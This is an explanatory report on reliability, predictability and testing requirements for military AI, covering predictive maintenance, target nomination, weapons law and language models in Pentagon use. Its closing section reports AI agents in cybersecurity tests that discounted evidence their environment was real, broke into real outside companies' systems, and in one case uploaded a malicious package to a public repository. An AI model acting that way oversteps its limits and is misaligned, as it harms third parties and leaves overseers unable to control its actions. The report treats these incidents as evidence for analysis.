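# Reliability and predictability requirements for military AI in logistics, decision support and combat

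## What reliability and predictability mean for military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast repairs, search documents, draft plans, pick out possible targets, fly aircraft and guide weapons. Each use raises the questions of how often the system may fail and how well the people in charge must be able to foresee what it will do. Governments have begun to address these questions in policy and law, but they have not settled how strict the requirements should be or whether the same requirements can apply to a parts catalogue and a missile.

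Suppose an air force uses the same image-recognition software for two jobs. In a maintenance hangar, the software examines photographs of engine blades, mistakes a scratch for a crack and orders an unnecessary replacement. The mistake wastes some money and an hour of a mechanic's time, but the mechanic can return the blade. Over a battlefield, the software examines drone video and labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. If an officer trusts the label and orders a strike, the driver dies and the mistake cannot be reversed.

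Both times the software put an object in the wrong class, and its error rate may have been identical in the two jobs. So the error rate can't settle by itself whether the software is good enough. A standard strict enough for the lorry could keep a useful tool out of the hangar for years while testers gathered evidence, and a standard that suits the hangar would be reckless over the battlefield. (The hangar isn't always forgiving, either. If the software had missed a real crack, the aircraft might have crashed. It matters which way a system errs, as well as where.)

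### Reliability, robustness and controllability

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, defines three of the terms. Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. These conditions are the places, weather, targets, data and enemy actions for which engineers designed and tested the system. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

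In the case of the lorry, reliability is how often the software labels vehicles correctly in the road and light conditions used in testing. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when snow falls or drivers start covering their loads with tarpaulins. Controllability depends on whether an officer can see the label, doubt it and call off the strike in time. Software can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a classifier that is nearly perfect in the desert may be useless in a forest, and a mediocre one may do little harm if somebody can always stop it.

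The memorandum also defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. It requires the AI that American security agencies adopt to have all four qualities, but it does not define predictability.

### Predictability

A better source for the term "predictability" is *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel says that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. The second requirement is understandability, and the first is predictability, meaning how well the people responsible for a system can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in the conditions where they use it.

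On this definition, predictability depends partly on people. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that it is neither static nor universally measurable, because it varies with the surroundings and with how well users can understand the system. A crew that has used a drone for two years will foresee more of its behaviour than a crew that has used it for two days. A manufacturer therefore can't list predictability on a data sheet as it might list a failure rate.

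In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability has a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. Any system that reacts to its surroundings is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, even if its rules are simple, because nobody knows exactly what it will encounter. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, since users often can't tell how the software reached its output.

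A system can be reliable and unpredictable. A program that learned air combat from millions of simulated fights might win 99 of every 100, yet its commander might have no idea whether the aircraft will climb, turn away or fly straight at its opponent. According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), such training is both attractive and dangerous because it produces manoeuvres that no human would have considered. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, by Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), treats unexpected outcomes as part of the predictability problem even when they are correct. For example, an effective turn can still endanger a pilot flying alongside who did not expect it.

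A system can also be predictable but unreliable. An example in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* is a targeting camera that might mistake trees for civilians. Such a camera could be wrong repeatedly near a wood, but if testing revealed the fault, soldiers would know to expect it there. The same article describes a worse case, an infrared sensor that registers the heat of several clustered radiators as people. If that error never appeared in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the fighting.

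How much a predictable fault matters depends on who acts on the output. If a system is known to make errors near trees, for example, that knowledge is very useful to a person who checks every result, because they can concentrate on the results from wooded areas. When the system acts by itself, the knowledge helps only if someone uses it to keep the system away from trees.

Good average performance can hide errors that users would not expect. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, observe that learned models can match or beat people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to a person. They regard such errors as predictable in principle, since the models output whatever is most probable given their training data. That may reassure an engineer, but it is less helpful to a supervisor in the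 field, who has learned to watch for the mistakes that tired people make and has to guess which image will cause the model's next strange error.

Restricting how a system is used can make it more predictable, even without a better understanding of its software. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, the surroundings, the period of operation and the area. For example, a gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles could behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways during an hour on a ship in open sea than during a month in a city.

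### The range of uses

Wood and colleagues discuss military AI starting with the targeting cell and ending with the back office. The order here is roughly the reverse, moving towards the use of force.

The most ordinary systems process information. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER is a search tool for defence policies, which together are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. Other tools use language models to answer emails and draft reports. Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. In logistics, the US Air Force uses a program called PANDA to predict which parts will need maintenance, and Airbus has demonstrated automatic refuelling of several uncrewed aircraft in flight.

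AI can also support planning. The American defence research agency DARPA began a programme called Gamebreaker in 2020, which had AI systems look for imbalances in commercial war games such as *StarCraft II*, in the hope of finding strategies that commanders overlook. The German project GhostPlay simulates drone swarms attacking air defences. Programs that nominate targets are closer to the use of force. According to journalists, Israel's Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. All these are decision-support systems, which give people analysis, options or recommendations but do not act themselves.

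Collaborative aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma are uncrewed jets meant to fly as subordinates of a human pilot. Their software may handle anything from saving fuel to choosing when to release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such systems predate the current wave of AI. A Swedish institute's 2017 count, cited by the ICRC, found 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition. Most used fairly simple, rule-based software for jobs like shooting down incoming rockets, so a weapon can be highly autonomous without being technically sophisticated.

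Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety that people should stop attacking, defending or regulating "AI" as though it were a single technology, because a valid criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. They compare two intelligence tools. Clearview AI's facial recognition raises familiar concerns about bias and false matches. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, raises few concerns about bias based on appearance, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because its training data included too little of the dialect. An audit for facial bias would not detect that problem.

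By the same reasoning, targeting support raises different problems from weapons. When a program recommends and a person decides, much of the danger lies in how the person responds. The wording and ranking of options can sway the choice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, can make approval a formality. Wood and colleagues think that a missile choosing its final target within limits operators have already set mostly raises problems of reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. If they are right, testing a target-nomination program without its users covers only part of what will decide the strike. For the missile, most of the attention should go to the machine itself.

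The argument has a gap, though, because Wood and colleagues sort their material by system and, for reasons of length, mostly set aside the circumstances of use. The spare blade and the lorry involve the same software and differ only in circumstances. Wood and colleagues concede in a footnote that an intelligence tool and a target-nomination tool can make the same mistake, and that the larger problem with the second comes from the significance of its output. Some weaknesses also occur in nearly every kind of system. Spazian and colleagues hold that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to faulty, missing or unrepresentative data. Outputs also move within an organisation, so a summary that a language model wrote for an office may end up in a target file. It therefore seems better to attach a requirement to a system in a particular use, and to follow its output to the place where somebody acts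 on it.

In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), Cummings rates AI-enabled weapons as the highest risk for both safety-criticality (the harm a failure can do) and non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs). Cummings considers generative AI, which includes language models, highly unsuitable for weapons on those grounds. Non-determinism also complicates testing, because a system that passes a trial once may fail an identical trial later.

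### What testing can prove

Assurance is the evidence, from before and during use, that a system meets its requirements. Much of it comes from test and evaluation, the trials that measure whether a system works as specified and is fit for its real use. The best possible result is a run of trials with no failures, and testers can calculate exactly how much evidence such a run provides.

Let p be the true chance that the system fails in any one trial. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p)^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a system as bad as p would very probably have failed at least once. At the customary 95% confidence, that means

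(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.95% chance (0.99 to the power of 299) of passing them all. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. At one trial a day, the three programmes would take about ten months, eight years and 82 years. If testers allow for one failure, the 1% case requires 473 trials instead of 299.

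A test run without failures doesn't prove that a system never fails. A system that fails on average once in 200 uses has a better than one-in-five chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The 1% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, and whether that limit is low enough depends on how often people use the system and what they use it on. Suppose the image software mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as launchers and never misses a real launcher. In a region with 10,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers, it will mark all ten launchers and about 100 civilian vehicles. About ten in every eleven marks will be wrong, even though the software is 99% accurate overall.

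The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames of the same lorry on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Wood and colleagues make a related point about training data. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Played as video, they would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours. Wood and colleagues accept that engineers probably chose the frames with care, but doubt that so little footage is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside its targets.

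The calculation also treats each trial as a random draw from the situations in which the system will be used, so the result holds only for situations like those in the trials. In the terms of the American memorandum, a run of trials without a failure is evidence of reliability but next to no evidence of robustness. Suppose testers complete 2,995 trials without a failure in clear air, but one real mission in ten takes place in thick smoke. They have ruled out a failure rate of 0.1% in clear air, but they have no evidence about smoke, where the system could fail every time. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 10%, and more trials in clear air would hardly change that.

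An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose the software fails whenever a lorry carries pipes in a certain arrangement, as one lorry in 10,000 does. A random test would rarely reveal the fault, but an enemy who discovers it can arrange pipes that way on every lorry near a position the software is watching, and make the failure happen daily. Nobody rearranges the scratches on the blades in the hangar to fool the camera, so the same number of trials without a failure is better evidence there than over the battlefield.

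Testing alone is unlikely to establish that a military AI system is reliable. When UNIDIR published a later report by Holland Michel, it warned that the harsh, adversarial conditions of conflict make representative data hard to collect, so a system may not perform in the field as it did in tests. Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This strong claim fits a weapon moving through a city better than one guarding a ship. Spazian and colleagues claim more cautiously that testing can't necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might meet in a complex environment, partly because systems interact in ways that no test of a single system would reveal.

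Test results also become less reliable as evidence over time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists drift, the decline of performance over time, among the hazards of AI-powered weapons, along with misclassified targets in unfamiliar conditions. A software update has a more sudden effect because, strictly, the 299 trials tested only the old version. If engineers can show that the update left the relevant part of the program unchanged, some of those results still count. This is hard to show for a retrained neural network, since a change meant to improve its response to one kind of image may alter its response to others, and the cautious course is to start counting again. A force that restarts the count with each monthly update will never reach 2,995 trials at one a day.

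### The legal minimum for weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons, whatever their own policies. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", as quoted in UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The United States has not joined. The duty clearly applies to a missile but not to a tool that orders engine blades. It is debatable whether a program that nominates targets is a means or method of warfare.

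The other rule is distinction. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. The ICRC treats reliability and predictability as essential to obeying this rule. A user activating an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. If the user also can't foresee what kinds of object the weapon will attack, they have little basis for believing that it will spare the lorry. One proposal would go further and ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict.

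How much explanation the law requires is still unsettled. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's centre for the law of war, first raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Neither Article 36 nor the rule of distinction specifies an acceptable failure rate, so the lawyers who review a weapon have to judge whether 299 trials without a failure, or 29,956, are enough.

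## Predicting equipment failures and supply needs

No weapons review covers the software that forecasts repairs and orders spare parts, so armed forces have to choose their own reliability standard for it. A low standard is enough for most parts, but a higher one is needed for forecasts about helicopter gearboxes and those that help decide what a unit takes to war.

### How predictive maintenance works

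*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, uses a tyre to illustrate three approaches to maintenance. Soldiers can drive on the tyre until it bursts, which may also wreck the suspension. They can replace it every three years or 30,000 miles, whatever its condition. Or they can use predictive maintenance, which draws on sensor readings and past records to replace the tyre shortly before it would have failed.

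Sensors record temperature, vibration and other readings while a machine runs, and mechanics record which parts they replaced and why. A model uses these records to estimate the chance that a part will fail within a certain time. The Air Force's PANDA program has two methods for this, according to *PANDA*, a guide from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. One analyses how components have failed in the past, and the other uses readings from the aircraft to detect a component that is getting worse. Failure history may show that a type of pump tends to wear out after 2,000 hours, but it can't reveal a crack in a particular pump that has flown for 300 hours.

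Somebody then has to choose how likely a failure must be to trigger a work order. If the threshold is a 10% chance of failure before the next scheduled check, a pump with an estimated 12% chance gets a work order and one with an 8% chance does not. A mechanic inspects the flagged pump, decides whether to replace it and records what they found. That record improves the data and shows whether the alert was right. If mechanics replaced every flagged pump and threw the old ones away uninspected, nobody would find out how many would have kept working.

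### What the American services have measured

The Pentagon told the services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that they still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. GAO made 16 recommendations and had closed nine by January 2026. The Navy now has specific metrics, a dashboard and annual reporting. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps have not yet shown GAO that they have measurable goals or routinely monitor results.

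The use of predictive maintenance software has spread. The Air Force's PANDA tool serves at least 16 types of aircraft and has generated more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to an Air Force count cited in the Potomac Officers Club's *Air Force Designates PANDA Predictive Maintenance Tool as CBM+ System of Record*. In October 2026, the repair company StandardAero extended its predictive tools to the Air Force's F100-220 engines, its fifth military engine programme (Comoglio, 2026, *StandardAero Wins USAF F100-220 Predictive Maintenance Contract*). But officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) described most of the service's AI maintenance work as experiments or market research.

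GAO collected these results from the services in 2022:

| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army aircraft | Four serious accidents avoided |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Navy F/A-18 and related jets | About 80% fewer episodes in which pilots suffered from low oxygen, pressure loss or similar problems |
| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | 32% less downtime and 6% higher availability after 18 months |
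| Eight Air Force C-5 transports | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million avoided in under two years |

In the most vivid case, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in the nose gearbox. An Army commander told the auditors that the gearbox might have failed within hours and that the warning may have saved two lives. This is plausible but can't be verified, because no crash occurred. Army officials admitted that they lacked the historical data to show that the forecasts had improved readiness. The steep fall in pilots' breathing and pressure problems is impressive, though other safety measures could explain some of it.

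AMATS, a system that airmen developed for the C-130J transport, has saved $180 million in maintenance costs, according to Roza (2026) in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance*. It replaces a poor method called "swaptronics", in which mechanics replaced the part most likely to be faulty, then the next most likely, often at tens of thousands of dollars each. They resorted to this because the Air Force had not bought access to the aircraft's detailed data. Availability seems harder to improve than cost. In a programme summary published by Aviation Week, Boeing reports a gain of 2–3% for foreign C-17 fleets that use its data service.

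None of these figures shows how many failures the software missed. C3 AI (2023), which developed PANDA with the Air Force, advertises 92% accuracy for "alerts scored". If this means that 92% of the alerts somebody checked were correct, few of those alerts were false alarms. But a score of alerts leaves out any failure that produced no alert. GAO quotes an airline's claim that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts are valid, which also leaves out failures that produced no prompt.

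### False alarms and misses

Missed failures and false alarms both need counting. In an invented example, an air force has 1,000 parts of one type, 20 of which will fail before the next scheduled check. Its model catches 90% of the failing parts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

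Only 18 of the 67 flagged parts, or 27%, are faulty. As with the missile launchers among ordinary vehicles, most flags are false alarms because sound parts outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, not because the model is especially bad. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, since a model that never flagged anything would classify 980 of 1,000 parts correctly, compared with 949 for this model.

If inspections are cheap, a model whose alerts are correct 27% of the time may be excellent. Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness* describes a pump on the KC-135 tanker that failed about two dozen times in four years, at an estimated $6.6 million in downtime, or roughly $275,000 per failure. Suppose the 1,000 parts are pumps like that one and an inspection costs $1,000. The air force would spend $67,000 on 67 inspections to avoid 18 failures that would have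 cost almost $5 million. If inspections reliably find the fault, acting on this model's alerts saves money as long as an inspection costs less than 27% as much as a failure.

False alarms cost more if mechanics replace flagged parts without inspecting them. Replacing the 49 sound parts, at $30,000 each, would cost nearly $1.5 million. There may also not be enough spares. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional ones to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135. If spares are short, a false alarm could use up a part that another aircraft needs to fly.

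False alarms also make people lose patience with the software. GAO reports that the crew in the Navy's first shipboard trial did not act on the software's prompts, partly because incorrect algorithms had made them sceptical. They acted on prompts more often in a second trial, after engineers corrected the algorithms and the Navy coached the crew. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* describes a similar problem at civil repair firms.

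Failing to act on a warning of equipment failure can be fatal. In November 2023, an Osprey tiltrotor crashed off Japan, killing eight American airmen, after a conventional detector without AI had warned the crew six times of metal chips in a gearbox. According to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot’s decision*, the guidance after three warnings was to land "as soon as practical", which left the decision to the pilot. The crew looked for other signs of trouble, saw none and flew on.

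The two misses in the table would be tolerable for a cabin light but not for a part that holds a rotor on. Lowering the threshold would catch more failing parts but also raise more false alarms. If the model then caught 19 of the 20 failing parts but flagged 15% of the sound ones, the air force would find one more bad part and get 98 more false alarms. For a rotor part, it should probably accept that trade, provided that mechanics have time to inspect all 166 flagged parts properly.

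The same model can make an aircraft safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it adds to the existing inspections or replaces some of them. Suppose scheduled inspections would find 19 of 20 failing parts, so that one fails in flight. If the model is used alongside the inspections and their misses are independent, only about one part will fail in every ten such batches. If the air force relies on the model and skips the inspections, the two parts the model misses in each batch will fail, twice as many as with inspections alone.

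Much of the savings from predictive maintenance comes from lengthening the interval between inspections. The Navy used predictive methods to adjust the maintenance intervals of H-1 components, including main rotor gearboxes, and estimated that it avoided $100 million in costs over five years. Officials told GAO that safety-critical scheduled maintenance must not lapse, and that anyone who extends an interval must be sure of the analysis.

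To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a system would have to catch 299 failing parts in a row. If 20 of every 1,000 parts fail, testers would have to follow about 15,000 parts to see that many failures. Even then, the result would cover only the types of failure that occurred in the trial. In 2024 another Osprey gear cracked without shedding the chips that the aircraft's detector is designed to find, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*. Even a long record of detecting chips would not have shown whether the detector could catch that crack.

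### Whether logistics is low-risk

A model with a wrong assumption about a gearbox can repeat its error on every aircraft that has that gearbox, so the missed faults will occur together, whereas a tired mechanic who overlooks a crack endangers one aircraft. Physical defects can also be shared across a fleet. Officials had known since 2014 that impurities in the steel of Osprey gears could cause cracks, and a Navy review, covered in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025), recommended fitting better gears by 2033 and adding vibration monitors. An air force can correct software faster than it can replace gears, but only after someone notices the error, which may happen late if the service doesn't monitor results.

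Even a good model can make wrong predictions from bad records. In testimony on the Osprey, GAO warned of unresolved problems with the integrity of maintenance data on parts that the services share, including critical parts with a limited life. If such a part moves from a Marine Corps aircraft to an Air Force one and its record loses 400 flying hours, the software will treat the part as younger than it is and recommend leaving it in place. An enemy with access to the database could delete the hours on purpose. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees the Air Force's mobility aircraft, told reporters that he asks vendors about their data sources because bad data will produce bad answers, DefenseScoop reported.

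Supply forecasting is also difficult because war changes what units need. The Air Force sends flying units abroad with spare parts meant to last 30 days. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study for the research institute RAND, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested machine-learning models against the current forecasting software on historical data from the A-10C attack aircraft. The models predicted failures better and would have saved money, but updating the current method with fresh data did nearly as well. DeFrank (2017) reports in *A Condition Based Maintenance Approach to Forecasting B-1 Aircraft Parts* that Air Force parts forecasts were only 57% accurate in fiscal 2016, with errors worth $5.5 billion of inventory.

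But that history comes mostly from peacetime flying. Zhang and colleagues doubt that packages based on it will be adequate in a war, and they note that AI can't estimate truly rare failures, which fighting may make more common. They suggest overstocking parts whose failures are rare and hard to predict, and retraining the models regularly. Retraining makes sense in a long war, but it does little for the first 30 days, the period the package has to cover, because the new data won't exist yet.

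Errors in the same kind of forecast are more serious when it covers blood or ammunition. In another invented example, a field hospital uses an average of 10 units of blood a week, and demand varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events). A weekly stock of 15 units is enough in 95% of weeks. If fighting doubles the average to 20, the same stock is enough in only 16% of weeks. Casualties also arrive in groups, so demand in the worst weeks would be higher than this model predicts. The hospital can't solve this by stockpiling blood, because it spoils. An infantry company can store extra ammunition, but if the forecast is too low, it may discover the shortage under attack, with the next delivery days away.

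The scale of these systems adds to the danger. *USAF Renews PTC Servigistics Contract for ESCAPE Program* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Air Force renewed its contract for the AI software it uses to manage a $76 billion parts network. A mistaken assumption about demand in a network that large could leave many bases short of the same part at once.

Uncrewed cargo delivery can hurt people more directly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift* reports that a Cessna 208 with autonomous flight software from Joby Aviation flew over the Pacific during a recent military exercise. Joby's head of autonomy, Maxime Gariel, says that suppliers of autonomous flight systems must keep surrounding aircraft and people safe. Even an aircraft carrying harmless cargo can crash into a house, so the reliability standard should depend on the aircraft's route and weight. The safety monitors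 that engineers are developing for uncrewed fighters would also be useful on cargo aircraft.

### A suitable requirement

A force can reasonably adopt a forecasting tool after a modest trial if a mechanic inspects every flagged part and scheduled inspections continue. The tool needs to find enough faults to justify the extra inspections, and the force should record failures that occurred without an alert as carefully as it records the alerts.

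Before a force uses a failure-prediction tool to lengthen inspection intervals on a flight-critical part, it should measure how often the tool misses each known type of failure, using enough real failures to support the claim. Mechanics should know which failures the tool can't detect and keep inspecting for those. The force should introduce the longer interval on a few aircraft first, and return to the old one if changes to the part, data or model undermine the evidence.

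For supplies people need to survive, planners should test the forecast against demand far above any in peacetime records. They should also hold a reserve sized by how long resupply would take, and let the unit's logisticians order more than the software recommends.

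## Commercial language models in military use

An air force can define what counts as a mistake for a program that only forecasts pump failures. This is harder for a general-purpose language model, which has no fixed task and may be used to summarise supply reports but also proposed for use in a weapon. The Pentagon has made such models available to its whole workforce. In 2026 it had a dispute with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, partly over whether such models are reliable enough for weapons that attack without a human decision.

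### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil is a website where American service members, civilian defence staff and contractors can use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini. Since August 2026, it has also offered xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Staff can use the military edition of ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

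Much of the work done on the site is office work. Officials have used it to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained of being unable to build agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps with other software. Yet the Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, so access is probably uneven.

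About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. A senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) said that by 22 September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the site, so the officials may have been counting different things. Neither figure is evidence of reliability, because people can use a tool every day without finding out how often it misleads them.

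The models on classified networks matter more for combat. On 1 May 2026 the War Department, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's press release listed seven companies and that Oracle joined that afternoon. The agreements cover networks for information classified up to secret, and others with tighter restrictions. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), they increased the number of approved suppliers of leading models on the most highly classified networks from one to eight.

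The department's stated purposes are to "streamline data synthesis", improve understanding of the situation and help people make decisions. These are too vague for a tester to set a pass mark. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. The range of uses is wide, since Central Command had already used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran.

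Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calls the earlier dependence on one model a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. That is a good reason to have several, but each makes its own errors, so a sergeant who has learned where Gemini tends to go wrong has to start again with Grok. Michael also told reporters that users of the Maven targeting system preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, which is useful to know but doesn't show how accurate the models are.

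### Why the requirement is hard to write

Nobody can test a model's reliability without knowing both the requirement and the conditions. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise a 40-page report on a river crossing. Every sentence of the summary is true, but it omits a line on page 31 saying that the bridge is too weak for tanks. The omission would not matter to a press officer, but it would be disastrous for a tank battalion. Whether the model failed depends on what the reader plans to do next, so testers cannot judge it with an answer key.

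For a language model, the operating conditions include the user's wording. The model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, given all the text so far, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and changing the wording changes the probabilities. "Is the bridge intact?" and "Explain why the bridge is still intact" may lead to opposite accounts. Testing a model with 299 questions in careful English reveals little about how it will respond to a tired lieutenant who types half a sentence and assumes the answer.

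A model can also fail by producing nothing useful. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A refusal that is a nuisance in an office could be as bad as a wrong answer in an air-defence post.

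Kane and Chaudhry argue that commercial language models change constantly, which makes it obsolete to test a model once and deploy it for good. A single version need not change, however. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The problem is that new versions keep being released, and each needs its own evidence of reliability. Pentagon strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release.

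If the department used five models for 20 kinds of task, and each supplier released a new version every two months, it would have 30 new versions to test each year. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take 299 failure-free results for each task on each version, or 179,400 a year. Computers can generate that many answers quickly, which makes language models far cheaper to test than missiles. But judging the answers, at ten minutes each, would take about 17 people working full time.

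### False statements and guess rates

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, so readers cannot identify the error from the wording. A mechanic can inspect a pump that a maintenance program has wrongly flagged, but someone reading a model's false statement that a village has no hospital has to find another source to check it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that polished recommendations that include precise coordinates will make operators too deferential.

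On HalluLens, a test of leading models, the models gave false answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. The test dates from April 2025, so the models in it are old.

More recent figures come from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.)

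The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", a name that invites misunderstanding. A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. It is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. On the other 41% of those questions, it did not guess. Two invented models show the difference it makes:

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 50 |
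| False answers | 5 | 5 |
| No answer attempted | 5 | 45 |
| Guess rate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of given answers that are false | 5% | 9% |

Model A has a much higher guess rate than Model B, but it makes no more false statements, and its answers are more likely to be true. Model B does better when both models can answer few of the questions correctly. If each could correctly answer only 10 of 100 questions about an obscure district, and their guess rates stayed the same, Model A would make 45 false statements and Model B nine. Armies often fight in places that few people have written about, so a low guess rate probably matters more to them than to most customers.

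The rate also comes from factual questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model leaves the line about the weak bridge out of a summary, or whether an officer would notice. To measure these, a force has to run tests with its own documents and officers.

### Models that act

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

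Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

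The four cases are better evidence about predictability than about reliability, because calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. The people in charge wrongly believed they knew where the models were operating. If they had hoped that a capable model would notice and stop, they would have been wrong about that too. A military exercise could go wrong in the same way if someone left an agent connected to a live network. An agent could also make the opposite error and treat a real attack as a drill.

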